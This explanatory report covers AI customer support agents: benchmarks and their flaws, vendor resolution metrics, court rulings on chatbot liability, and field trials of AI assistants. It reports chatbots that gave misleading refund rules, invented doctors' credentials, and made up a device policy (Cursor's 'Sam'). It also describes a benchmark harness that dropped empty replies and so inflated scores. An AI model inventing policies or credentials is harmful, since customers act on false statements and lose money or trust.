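Some subjects are best kept away from the AI. A firm might send legal threats, suspected fraud or a death in the family straight to a person. Intercom, which sells an AI support agent called Fin, lets its clients write procedures that end by transferring the customer to a person. Other companies put fixed code between the model and the customer to block any reply or action that breaks a rule. Customers are also starting to use their own AI programs to ask for refunds and cancellations, and the research firm Sacra reports that Sierra now offers businesses controls over what those programs may do.

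These limits all reduce the share of requests the AI can settle. Contrary Research, in a profile of Sierra, warns that an AI with too many constraints may be unhelpful and put customers off. In the previous section's invented example, limits that cut the resolution rate from 50 to 40 percent would roughly halve the firm's saving, from $1.40 to $0.68 per request. A firm therefore gains most from limits that catch only the few expensive cases.

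### Testing an AI support agent

Mei Davis's case is one of 115 shop cases in the original τ-bench (tau-bench), which also has 50 airline cases. When a conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct result. Mei's case passes only if the AI has returned the bottle, changed nothing else, and told her both $54.04 and $41.64, in any wording. This makes scoring quick and objective but incomplete, since an AI that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would also pass.

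A support department gets the same request many times, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an AI succeeds on *every one* of k tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. If each try succeeds 90 percent of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. In practice researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. Their estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

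pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an AI passes a task in six of eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so pass^4 is about 21 percent.

In 2024 GPT-4o passed 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single try, but it passed slightly under 25 percent in all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been only 2 percent. It was higher because the AI passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. A firm can therefore find the kinds of request that the AI reliably gets wrong and send them to people, whereas random failures would be much harder to avoid.

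Newer versions of the test have added harder work. In June 2025, Barres and colleagues at Sierra released τ²-bench, which added technical support tasks for mobile phones. The AI has to tell the customer how to change the phone's settings herself. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), a paper on voice systems, scores fell by 18 to 25 points when the AI had to guide someone instead of doing everything itself. In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which added the invented bank and phone calls and corrected some of the older tasks.

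Many of those tasks needed correcting. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, found that about a tenth of the airline and shop tasks were still invalid in the version they started from. They also found a flaw in the scoring. The test treated an empty reply from a model as a technical fault, tried again up to three times, and then left the conversation out of the average. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93 percent on the airline tasks this way, but 29 percent when Yano and colleagues counted its empty replies as failures.

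A Japanese version of the test fixes both problems. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some large models passed on a single try, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline | Online shop | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 84.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 83.3 | 85.1 | 96.2 |

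Scores on the unchanged tasks tend to be somewhat lower in Japanese than in English. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, also ranked newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI above these two on its general index. The table may therefore understate what the best systems can do in English.

Models do much worse on banking tasks. When Sierra released its banking test, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5 percent of tasks on one try. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 percent, though it passed only 20.6 percent on all four tries. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, 51.3 percent, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 within a point of it. The best score has doubled in nine months, but the best model still fails about half the tasks. Searching the documents is only part of the difficulty. When Shi, Zytek and colleagues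 gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best score at the time was only about 40 percent.

An agent's reliability depends heavily on how well the system around the model is built. In τ^τ-Bench, AI coding programs had to build a support agent from a firm's handbooks, emails and call recordings, and could question a simulated client. The best program's agents passed 23.9 percent of the test conversations. Agents that an expert built with a model's help passed 82.2 percent overall and 79.8 percent for the bank. Few firms would do as well, because the expert had written part of the benchmark and knew the correct rules. The coding programs did too little research: they searched the bank's roughly 1,700 files by keyword, opened fewer than 80, and asked the client almost no questions. When some rules could be learned only from the client, programs that asked at least four questions scored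 three times as high as those that asked none.

These scores can't be used directly as error rates in the break-even calculation. The leaderboards rank only AI systems, so they don't show how often a support worker would fail the same tasks. The tasks are also harder than a typical day's messages, many of which are about where a parcel is. And wrongly refusing a refund counts as a failure just as paying a stranger does, although the firm's losses are very different.

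### On the phone

Sacra's *Sierra Becomes Primary Voice Channel* estimates that about 80 percent of US customer service contacts still happen by phone. Phone calls are harder for an AI than chats because the AI has to understand speech over a bad line and work out when the caller has finished speaking.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems on the same 278 airline, shop and phone-support tasks used to test text systems. The best text model passed 85 percent of them. Voice systems passed 31 to 51 percent with clear audio, and 26 to 38 percent with background noise and a range of accents.

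Voice systems have improved quickly. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it answers. In the typical failed call it describes, street noise and an unfamiliar accent garble the caller's name, so the identity check fails. The AI asks her to spell it, then loses track of her corrections over the next few turns.

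Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Multilingual*, tested voice systems in six languages with 4,500 simulated calls. xAI's Grok did best, completing 75.1 percent of tasks on average. Across all the systems, results in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were close to those in English, but results in Mandarin were 8 points lower and in Korean nearly 15. Identity checks were a large part of the problem. The systems found the right customer in 81 to 85 percent of English calls but only 26 to 56 percent of Korean ones, often because callers gave the family name first and the AI entered the names in the wrong order.

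Every system in the test interrupted the caller in at least three quarters of its calls. Grok's calls lasted almost 25 minutes on average, compared with 12 to 14 for the others, and in a third of them it talked for more than 45 seconds without stopping. Unlike the simulated callers, real ones can hang up, so a firm that puts such a system on its phone line might resolve fewer requests than the test suggests.

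### What vendors report and charge

In the benchmarks, a program checks whether the AI did the right thing. Vendors' resolution rates are based on conversations with real customers, but nobody checks most of those conversations, and vendors profit from publishing a high rate.

In March 2026 Intercom reported that Fin's average resolution rate was 67 percent across more than 7,000 client teams and rising by about one percentage point a month. Dynamic Business' *The complete guide to AI-native customer support platforms in 2026*, which covers 44 products, describes claims of resolution rates above 70 percent as standard. These averages depend on what each client lets the AI answer, and clients who gave up on a product presumably drop out of its average.

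Fin costs $0.99 per "outcome", and CostBench's *All Intercom Fin Plans & Pricing* found that price unchanged in October 2026, with no charge for unresolved conversations. Sacra estimates that Sierra charges $0.99 to $1.50 per successful resolution. Intercom's managers defend this kind of pricing in Stripe's interview *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, arguing that clients can judge Fin's resolutions for themselves and often know what a resolution by a person costs them.

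Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer asks for no further help after the last answer from Fin, its AI agent. This includes conversations in which the customer believed a wrong answer or gave up. Clients also pay the $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that they designed to end with a transfer to a person, so they can be billed for more outcomes than the number of problems Fin solved alone.

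Containment can overstate success. Suppose 1,000 customers start a chat and 750 never reach a support worker. Of those 750, 80 leave without an answer and another 70 come back the next day with the same problem. Containment is 75 percent, but the AI solved the problem for only 600 customers, or 60 percent. Intercom's definition would probably give a figure between the two, because it counts customers who go silent as successes, but only if the AI answered them.

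The difference affects how much the firm saves. In the earlier invented example, a worker's time costs $6 per request and escalated requests take 20 percent longer. With a resolution rate of 67 percent and a price of $0.99 per resolution, the firm saves $2.96 per request before counting the cost of errors. If a fifth of the "resolved" customers return and need a support worker, the saving falls to about $2.00. If they give up instead, the firm still saves $2.96 for now, and the customers bear the loss.

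## Who pays when an AI support agent is wrong?

If a firm assumes that every customer who goes silent has had their problem solved, its AI's mistakes cost it nothing unless a misled customer complains, leaves or sues. People who expect AI to take over support early tend to assume that few customers will do so, and that firms face little legal liability for small mistakes. Recent rulings only partly support this view. Judges have refused to let firms blame the software, but the sums they have awarded are tiny relative to a support department's budget.

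### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling after a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out bereavement claims after the trip.

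Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a support worker said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). The evidence did not show whether the worker mentioned the rule on late claims. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the refund on November 17. The airline refused. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

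Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal. It settles most small claims of up to $5,000 in British Columbia, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *BC Court of Appeal Decision on the CRT's Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes*. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case on paper without a hearing.

Rivers treated the case as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer has to show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it told her something untrue or misleading, that it was careless in doing so, that she reasonably relied on what it said, and that she lost money as a result. The duty followed from the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer. The dispute was mostly about carelessness and reliance.

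Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot is part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for everything on its website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another.

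The airline's last defence was that its tariff, the contract with its passengers, protected it. This failed because the airline never produced the relevant part. A firm that did produce a clear term might do better, so the decision leaves open how far a company can protect itself through its contract terms.

Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and the tribunal's $125 fee brought the total to $812.02. The damages seem to be $20 too low because of two uncorrected arithmetic errors. The two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, and Rivers made another $10 error when he added taxes to the first reduced fare. Without these errors, the damages would have been $670.88.

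It is unclear whether an AI made up the sentence that misled Moffatt or a person wrote it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as an example of an AI that fills a gap in its knowledge with an invented policy, but Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place nearly three weeks before ChatGPT was released. This makes no difference to liability, because Rivers held the airline to the same standard for a chatbot as for a static web page.

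Moffatt came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other judges, and Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, points out that the tribunal is not a court. Lawyers still start from it. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) asks whether a company is responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements, and it begins with Moffatt although its subject is South Africa.

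The error cost the airline $812 directly, plus staff time and bad publicity. Few customers would spend fifteen months pursuing a few hundred dollars. If one in twenty misled customers did, and the others absorbed the loss, the airline would pay about $41 per misled customer on average, well under the break-even error cost of $93 in the earlier invented example. A firm with those figures would keep its chatbot, and its customers would bear most of the harm.

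### Rulings in 2026

Two years later a more senior court heard much the same defence. Aesthetify, a German company that sells beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. The company's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 the chatbot said, when asked about them, that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two more questions, it gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Neither man had completed specialist training. The chatbot ended every reply by offering an appointment.

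Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, demanded that the company promise not to repeat the claims and pay €260 for the warning letter. The company switched the chatbot off and brought it back with two safeguards. The chatbot was instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter removed the word from its replies. The company admitted the mistake but refused to sign the promise or pay, so the association sued. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point.

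The company had argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, so the answers were not the company's own conduct. An outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's web pages, which contained no false titles. Nobody could establish whether the question, the data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. The company also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles.

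The judges compared the chatbot with a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated the output of such a program as the conduct of the company behind it, even though no person decides on each document. The judges also reasoned that the company had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it, because it had stopped the false answers without difficulty. According to an English summary by the law firm Härting, a chatbot's replies count as the conduct of the company that uses it.

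The company had to pay the €260, with interest, and the costs of the case. It faces a fine of up to €250,000, or up to six months' detention for its directors, for any further culpable breach. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not yet final in June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice open.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The principle was much the same in both cases, but the way of enforcing it differed. Moffatt had to lose money, keep a screenshot and argue for over a year. In the Hamm case, an association could sue over a misleading statement even if nobody had lost anything.

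The order also makes a repeat mistake more expensive. The first mistake about the doctors' titles cost the company little, but the next could cost more than any plausible saving on labour, so blocking the word was the obvious response. This helps customers less than it could, because the repaired chatbot gives a neutral reply to someone who asks whether Dr. Rick is a specialist, when it should say "no".

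Other German rulings that spring concerned false statements about third parties, not customers. In LG München I (2026), Munich's regional court held Google directly liable for untrue claims about companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, because it considered them Google's own content. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, according to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that the company will appeal. In Hamburg, a court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim about an association's funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). Although these cases have little bearing on refunds and parcels, they make it harder for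 any German firm to argue that its customers should not have believed its AI.

### Cursor and the policy that did not exist

Some wrong answers cost a firm money even without legal action. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a program that helps developers write code, were logged out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to the company and got an email from "Sam", an AI support agent. According to eWeek, Sam wrote that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The company had no such rule.

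Goldman (2025) writes in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the user's account spread among developers on Reddit and Hacker News, and that reports of cancelled subscriptions followed. Some customers were angrier about the bot's human name than about the false rule. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised and said that users could work on several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* adds that the company refunded the developer who had complained and began labelling AI replies to support emails. The logouts came from a software bug that appeared on slow connections.

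As that bug suggests, a wrong answer can do harm that a refund does not fix. A customer who is told that a fault is company policy has no reason to keep reporting it, so the firm takes longer to find out that something is broken.

Goldman gives no count of the cancellations. If 1,000 customers who each paid $20 a month had left, one email would have cost the company $240,000 a year. Spread over a million AI replies, that loss is 24 cents a reply. The cancellations didn't hold the company back. In December 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Cursor was worth $29 billion and was using AI to handle 80 percent of its own employees' support requests. In June 2026, SpaceX said it would go ahead with its purchase of the firm for $60 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Losing those customers might have slowed a weaker company more.

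Cursor's customers were also better able than most to catch the error, because they understood software and discussed their problems in public. Another customer, Melanie Warrick, told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned reply several times without fixing her problem. She stopped using the product. Departures like hers go unreported, and a firm may never connect them with its support.

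### The same desk gets both kinds of request

All these cases began with an everyday question. What a wrong answer can do varies enormously from one such question to the next:

| Request | What a wrong answer can do | Can the firm put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | The customer waits an extra day or writes again | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Why is my bill so high? | She pays money she doesn't owe | Usually, if she notices |
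| Can I pay my loan late this month? | She gets a late fee and a mark on her credit record | Partly, and slowly |
| Does my insurance cover this? | She drops a valid claim or misses the deadline | Often not after the deadline |
| I can't get into my account | A stranger gets in and empties it | Only if the money is still traceable |
| Can I take this with my other tablets? | She takes a dangerous combination | Often not |
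| I think I smell gas | She stays in the house | No |

It may be hard for a firm to give the AI only the requests at the top of the table and leave the rest to people, because many companies get several kinds of request through the same chat window. Aesthetify's chatbot booked appointments, which is among the most routine support tasks, but it also told patients who was qualified to operate on them.

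A request can also move down the table during a conversation. For example, a customer writes to her gas supplier about an unusually high bill. The AI explains the tariff and offers to spread the payments, and she then mentions that the kitchen has smelled odd for a week. A gas leak may explain both the bill and the smell, so an AI that classified the conversation as billing has to recognize that it is now an emergency. Similarly, a customer who asks an online pharmacy about a late parcel may be waiting for insulin.

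These rare cases can account for most of the average cost of an error. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 wrong answers cost a firm $5 each, and that one costs $100,000. The average is about $105, above the $93 break-even in the earlier example. If the firm can recognise that one case and pass it to a person in time, the average falls to $5. A manager who reviewed a few hundred mistakes would probably see none of the expensive kind and conclude that the agent's errors were cheap.

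Amr Awadallah, whose company Vectara sells tools for reducing AI errors, told Goldman that businesses worry most about a false belief that leads an AI to do something destructive. Goldman gives the example of a wire transfer that the recipient refuses to return. As firms let AI support agents take more actions, more customer requests belong in the lower half of the table.

### Firm, vendor, insurer, customer

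Under the Canadian and German rulings, the firm is responsible to the customer even if another company built the AI. In the Hamm case, the outside developer was not a defendant, and its involvement in the chatbot did not help the clinic's defense. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, whom Heaton cites, argue that the law should generally treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it, just as it treats a human employee as acting for the employer.

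The firm's contract with the vendor determines whether it can recover its loss. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at a multiple of the fees, often one year's worth. If a vendor charges $0.99 per resolution and resolves 100,000 requests a year, a cap of one year's fees is $99,000. That would cover a hundred cases like Moffatt's, but not a serious data theft or a large group claim.

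A more generous cap might tell the buyer something about the vendor. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, studies promises of this kind in expert services. AI makes everyone's output look equally good, so a client can't tell from the work whether the provider still has people able to catch the AI's mistakes. A promise to pay for failures can reveal it, because the promise costs less to a provider who seldom fails. In Bauer's model its expected cost per case is

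θ · π · (1 − ρ) · Λ

where π is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, ρ the chance that a person rescues such a case, θ the chance that the client can prove a failure, and Λ the amount the provider would really have to pay. If the AI fails in 10 percent of cases, clients can prove half of the failures, and the provider promises €1,000, then a provider who rescues 80 percent of failures expects to pay €10 per case. One who rescues 20 percent expects to pay €40. Only the first can easily afford to promise more.

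The liability caps that Bauer finds usual in business contracts, one or two times the provider's fee, are too low to show which providers are good. Across the occupations he covers, a cap has to be at least 2.4 times the fee to distinguish any good provider from a bad one. Bauer calibrated these figures by choosing values to fit published evidence and his reading of the law, and he describes his parameters as "identified in sign and order of magnitude, not estimated". His occupations are software development, legal research, radiology, audit and social work, so applying the result to vendors of AI support agents is an extrapolation.

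Insurance covers little of the everyday loss, because a policy with a $10,000 deductible per claim never pays anything towards a case like Moffatt's. Insurance matters for rare large losses, but insurers have grown warier of those. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings that many American insurers use, issued optional clauses, starting in January 2026, that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to sell a new kind of policy, which covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. An AI that was wrong 5 percent of the time when assessed would not trigger such a policy unless its performance got worse.

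In Bauer's model, any insurance payout still reaches the customer who suffered the loss. But if every firm pays the same premium regardless of its record, no firm has a financial reason to make fewer mistakes, and customers can't judge a firm's quality from its promise to pay. Premiums that rise with a firm's error rate would restore the incentive, as Catalini and colleagues also hope.

That leaves the customer, who first has to realise that the answer was wrong. *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) stresses that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent checking. A customer who asks an insurer's AI whether her policy covers a burst pipe, and is wrongly told that it doesn't, will probably pay the plumber herself. To get her money back, she then has to prove what the AI told her. Moffatt had taken a screenshot, but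 most people don't, and the firm holds the only full record of the conversation.

If customers can prove only half of the errors, a firm that pays exactly the loss for each proven error pays for only half of the harm. Bauer likewise argues that the payment agreed in a contract has to exceed the loss to make up for failures that nobody can prove, but that courts in some countries strike out payments much larger than the loss. Moffatt received the loss, minus $20 because of an error by the tribunal, and nothing more.

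Finally, the claim has to be worth bringing. In Bauer's model, a client sues only if she expects to win at least what suing will cost. He sets the fixed cost of enforcing a claim at about €2,000 in Germany, €4,500 in the United Kingdom and €7,500 in the United States. These values are also calibrated, but even rough figures are enough to show that nobody will go to an ordinary court over a $40 refund. Moffatt's claim was worth bringing because British Columbia has a tribunal that charges $125 and doesn't require a lawyer. Without such a tribunal, a customer with the same screenshot would probably have given up.

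### When small errors add up

An AI support agent can repeat a mistake far more often than a person can. A support worker who misunderstands the refund rule misleads only the customers she talks to, while an AI with the same misunderstanding may give the wrong answer to everyone who asks.

Suppose a bank's AI tells 200,000 customers that they can't reclaim a $20 fee when they can. The total loss is $4 million. No one will hire a lawyer over $20, but a lawyer who takes a quarter of the proceeds could earn $1 million by representing them all in a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Bauer accounts for this by multiplying the stakes of an American consumer's claim by eight, again a figure he chose. Arbitration clauses make class actions less likely, since they often require each customer to bring her complaint alone.

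A language model also makes such a suit harder to frame, because it may not give everyone the same answer. Aesthetify's chatbot produced three different false titles in reply to three questions. Lawyers would have to find out which customers received a false answer and which of them believed it. But the firm's stored conversations, which it can also use to improve its AI, would show who received one.

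Even with class actions, the firm may pay far less than the harm. If the bank has a one in ten chance of having to repay the whole $4 million, its expected cost is $400,000. That raises its cost per wrong answer from nothing to $2, a tenth of the customer's $20 loss. Legal fees and bad publicity would add to it.

Public bodies and consumer associations can act without waiting for victims to come forward. One example is the court order in Hamm, which carries a heavy fine for repetition. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a firm has misled consumers and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Such powers matter most for errors too small for customers to pursue, but officials have to notice the errors first, and a wrong answer in a private chat is much harder to notice than a false advertisement.

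### Is the liability too heavy or too light?

The rulings may usefully restrain automation, because a firm that must answer for its AI has a reason to test it, restrict what it may do, and keep people on the requests where a mistake would be expensive. The cases give this view some support. Air Canada said it would correct its chatbot, Aesthetify added safeguards within weeks, and Cursor began to label its AI.

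None of the three replaced its AI with human agents. Aesthetify took its chatbot offline only long enough to repair it, and Cursor kept AI as the first filter for its support emails. Liability changed the software and the disclosures, which may be all we should want from it, but these cases don't show that it slowed automation.

The other view is that firms face too little liability to protect their customers. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that American courts should hold the companies that make chatbots accountable for the harm they cause. He is concerned with chatbots in general, and in customer support the firm that deploys the chatbot is a more direct target. Whichever company is held liable, the evidence on ordinary errors favours this view. Even Moffatt's famous case cost the airline less than a few days of a support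 worker's wages. Customers have to notice the error, prove it and find a cheap place to complain, and most who fail at any step never appear in a record.

Heavier liability has drawbacks. The easiest way for a firm to avoid false statements is to say less, and an AI that answers every difficult question with a link to the terms and conditions protects the firm but does not help the customer. Higher damages for AI errors alone would also give firms a reason to use human agents even where they make more mistakes than AI. The rule in Moffatt avoids this bias because it applies equally to a web page, a chatbot and a person on the phone. The break-even formula implies that this rule would not slow automation once an AI made fewer errors than support workers.

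Easier ways to complain would help customers with small losses more than larger awards would. A firm could send each customer a transcript as proof of what the agent said, and a tribunal like British Columbia's makes a claim of a few hundred dollars worth bringing. A $20 fee isn't worth even that much trouble, so the customer depends on a regulator, an association, or a lawyer who finds 200,000 others with the same complaint.

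## What do field experiments show about speed and quality?

Court rulings and news stories concern single wrong answers. To measure AI's overall effect on support, researchers compare workers who have an AI system with similar workers who don't, across thousands or millions of ordinary requests. The most reliable comparisons are randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who gets the system, so managers can't reserve it for their best people. Most of this research concerns AI assistants, and much of the scarcer evidence on AI support agents comes from one trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company.

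### An assistant for technical questions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data from the small-business software company cover 3 million chats by 5,172 support workers. Of those workers, 1,636 got the AI assistant, most in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter.

Who got the assistant first depended largely on logistics. Workers had to attend a three-hour online training session before using it, and only two employees of the AI supplier ran these sessions, alongside their other duties. The company had also bought a limited number of licences. Managers staggered training within each team to keep customers from waiting too long, so close colleagues started at different times. About 5 percent of the average team had the assistant in October 2020, and about 70 percent had it by January 2021.

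The researchers could therefore compare the change in a worker's output when she got the assistant with the change over the same months among colleagues who were still waiting. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate and write it as an equation:

y_it = α_i + δ_t + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of problems that worker i solves per hour in month t. α_i is her usual level, and δ_t covers anything that affects all workers that month, such as tax season. X_it is her time in the job, and ε_it is random variation. AI_it is 1 once she has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the gain from having the assistant.

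Workers solved 1.97 problems an hour before they got the assistant, and the estimated gain was 0.30 problems an hour, or 15 percent. A cruder comparison that does not adjust for each worker's usual productivity and experience gives 24 percent, because the workers who got the assistant were already better than those who never did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 14 percent in their 2023 draft, which people still quote, and 15 percent in the version published in 2025. In a small lottery the company held in August 2020, 22 workers won early access and improved by about as much as those in the main study.

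On average, workers became faster with no loss of quality. The average chat, which had taken 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers ran more chats at once. The share of problems they solved rose slightly from 82 percent, but the increase could be due to chance. Customer satisfaction didn't change.

The effect varied widely with workers' skill. The least skilled fifth of workers, ranked on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, solved 36 percent more problems an hour with the assistant. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied and slightly less likely to have their problem solved. New workers started at about 1.8 problems an hour and reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it.

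The way the supplier trained the assistant probably explains this. It used the company's own past chats and marked those of the best workers, so the suggestions reflected the habits of people who were good at the job. Newcomers could learn a lot from them, while the best workers were mostly getting their own advice back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted the best workers or tempted them to send a passable reply when they could have written a better one.

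The assistant also saved more time on fairly uncommon questions than on common ones. Half of all chats concerned either payroll and taxes or access to an account, and the assistant shortened these by about 10 percent. The reduction was largest, 14 percent, for fairly uncommon topics, and was 11 percent for the rarest. Workers already know how to reset a password, so advice on passwords saves them little time. A question about deducting child support from an employee's wages may send a worker to the manual while the customer waits. An assistant therefore helps most with requests that a firm would be unlikely to hand to an AI support agent, at least at first.

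Workers used only about 38 percent of the assistant's suggestions, and they seem to have learned from the ones they used. The supplier's software sometimes crashed, leaving workers without help for a few minutes to a few hours. During these crashes, workers who had been using the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, except for those who had usually ignored its advice. Crashes were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, so this evidence is only suggestive.

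### Alibaba's assistant for new workers

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested an AI assistant at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, which received about 400,000 requests a day for help with returns, refunds and other problems after a purchase. Chats lasted under eight minutes on average, and fixed procedures set what a worker could offer. In January 2024, Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job to have the assistant for four weeks. It suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it.

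Workers used a suggestion from the assistant in about a fifth of their chats, and 18 percent of them never used one. Ni and colleagues therefore give two sets of results, one for having access to the assistant and one for using it.

Access to the assistant cut the time it took to identify the customer's problem by 7.9 percent and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 percent. It raised the average rating by 0.042 points out of five. On days with ratings, access raised use of the assistant by about 23 percentage points, so the estimated effect of use on ratings is 0.042 divided by 0.23, or 0.18 points. This estimate assumes that having the assistant on the screen has no effect unless workers use it. The researchers checked this with workers who never used the assistant and found that their results stayed the same.

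The assistant's estimated effect on the share of chats followed by a repeat contact was zero, give or take half a percentage point. After 38 percent of chats, the customer came back within three days about the same issue. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave workers no new powers. If the rules don't entitle a customer to a refund, a worker with the assistant can tell her so sooner and more pleasantly, and may well get a higher rating, but can't give her the refund.

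As at the software company, the weakest workers gained and the strongest lost. Ni and colleagues ranked workers by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access raised the bottom fifth's average rating by 0.81 points and lowered the top fifth's by 0.28.

Both figures may be too large. Some workers at the bottom had just had a bad month and would have recovered anyway. But the bottom workers with access to the assistant improved by 0.80 points between the two periods, almost exactly the effect that Ni and colleagues attribute to the assistant, so there is hardly any room for such a recovery. Part of the decline at the top could come from workers who had had an unusually good month. Repeat contacts are better evidence that the best workers' service suffered, because they were not used to rank workers. They rose by 0.9 percentage points among the top fifth and did not change significantly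 among the rest.

Ni and colleagues suggest that multitasking may be to blame. A Taobao worker usually has two or three chats open at once. When the best workers used the assistant, they spent longer away in other chats, took longer to reply in the later stages of a chat, and had more customers return within ten minutes. The increase in time away is statistically weak. These workers were the best only relative to others in the trial, where the average time in the job was about four months.

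### What an assistant can't fix

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a third experiment at an American meal-delivery company in 2021, covering 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. The workers got an AI assistant on randomly chosen dates. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, workers with the assistant replied 22 percent faster and sent more messages. A language model rated their messages as more informative and, above all, more sympathetic. The researchers estimate that a worker on her first day would reply about 70 percent faster with the assistant. Overall, having the assistant was equivalent to nearly five months of experience.

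The benefit depended on why the customer had written. When customers wanted to cancel a subscription, the assistant helped workers find out why and suggest alternatives, and the customers' mood improved noticeably. Workers also replied faster to customers complaining for the second or third time, but those customers' mood barely changed. Many of these complaints came from recurring faults, such as late deliveries, that nobody in the chat could fix. Alibaba ran into much the same limit.

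Another result is relevant to AI support agents that escalate to people. When customers had already dealt with an automated chatbot, very quick replies from a person using the assistant made them suspect that they were still talking to a machine. In these chats, slower replies improved the customer's mood.

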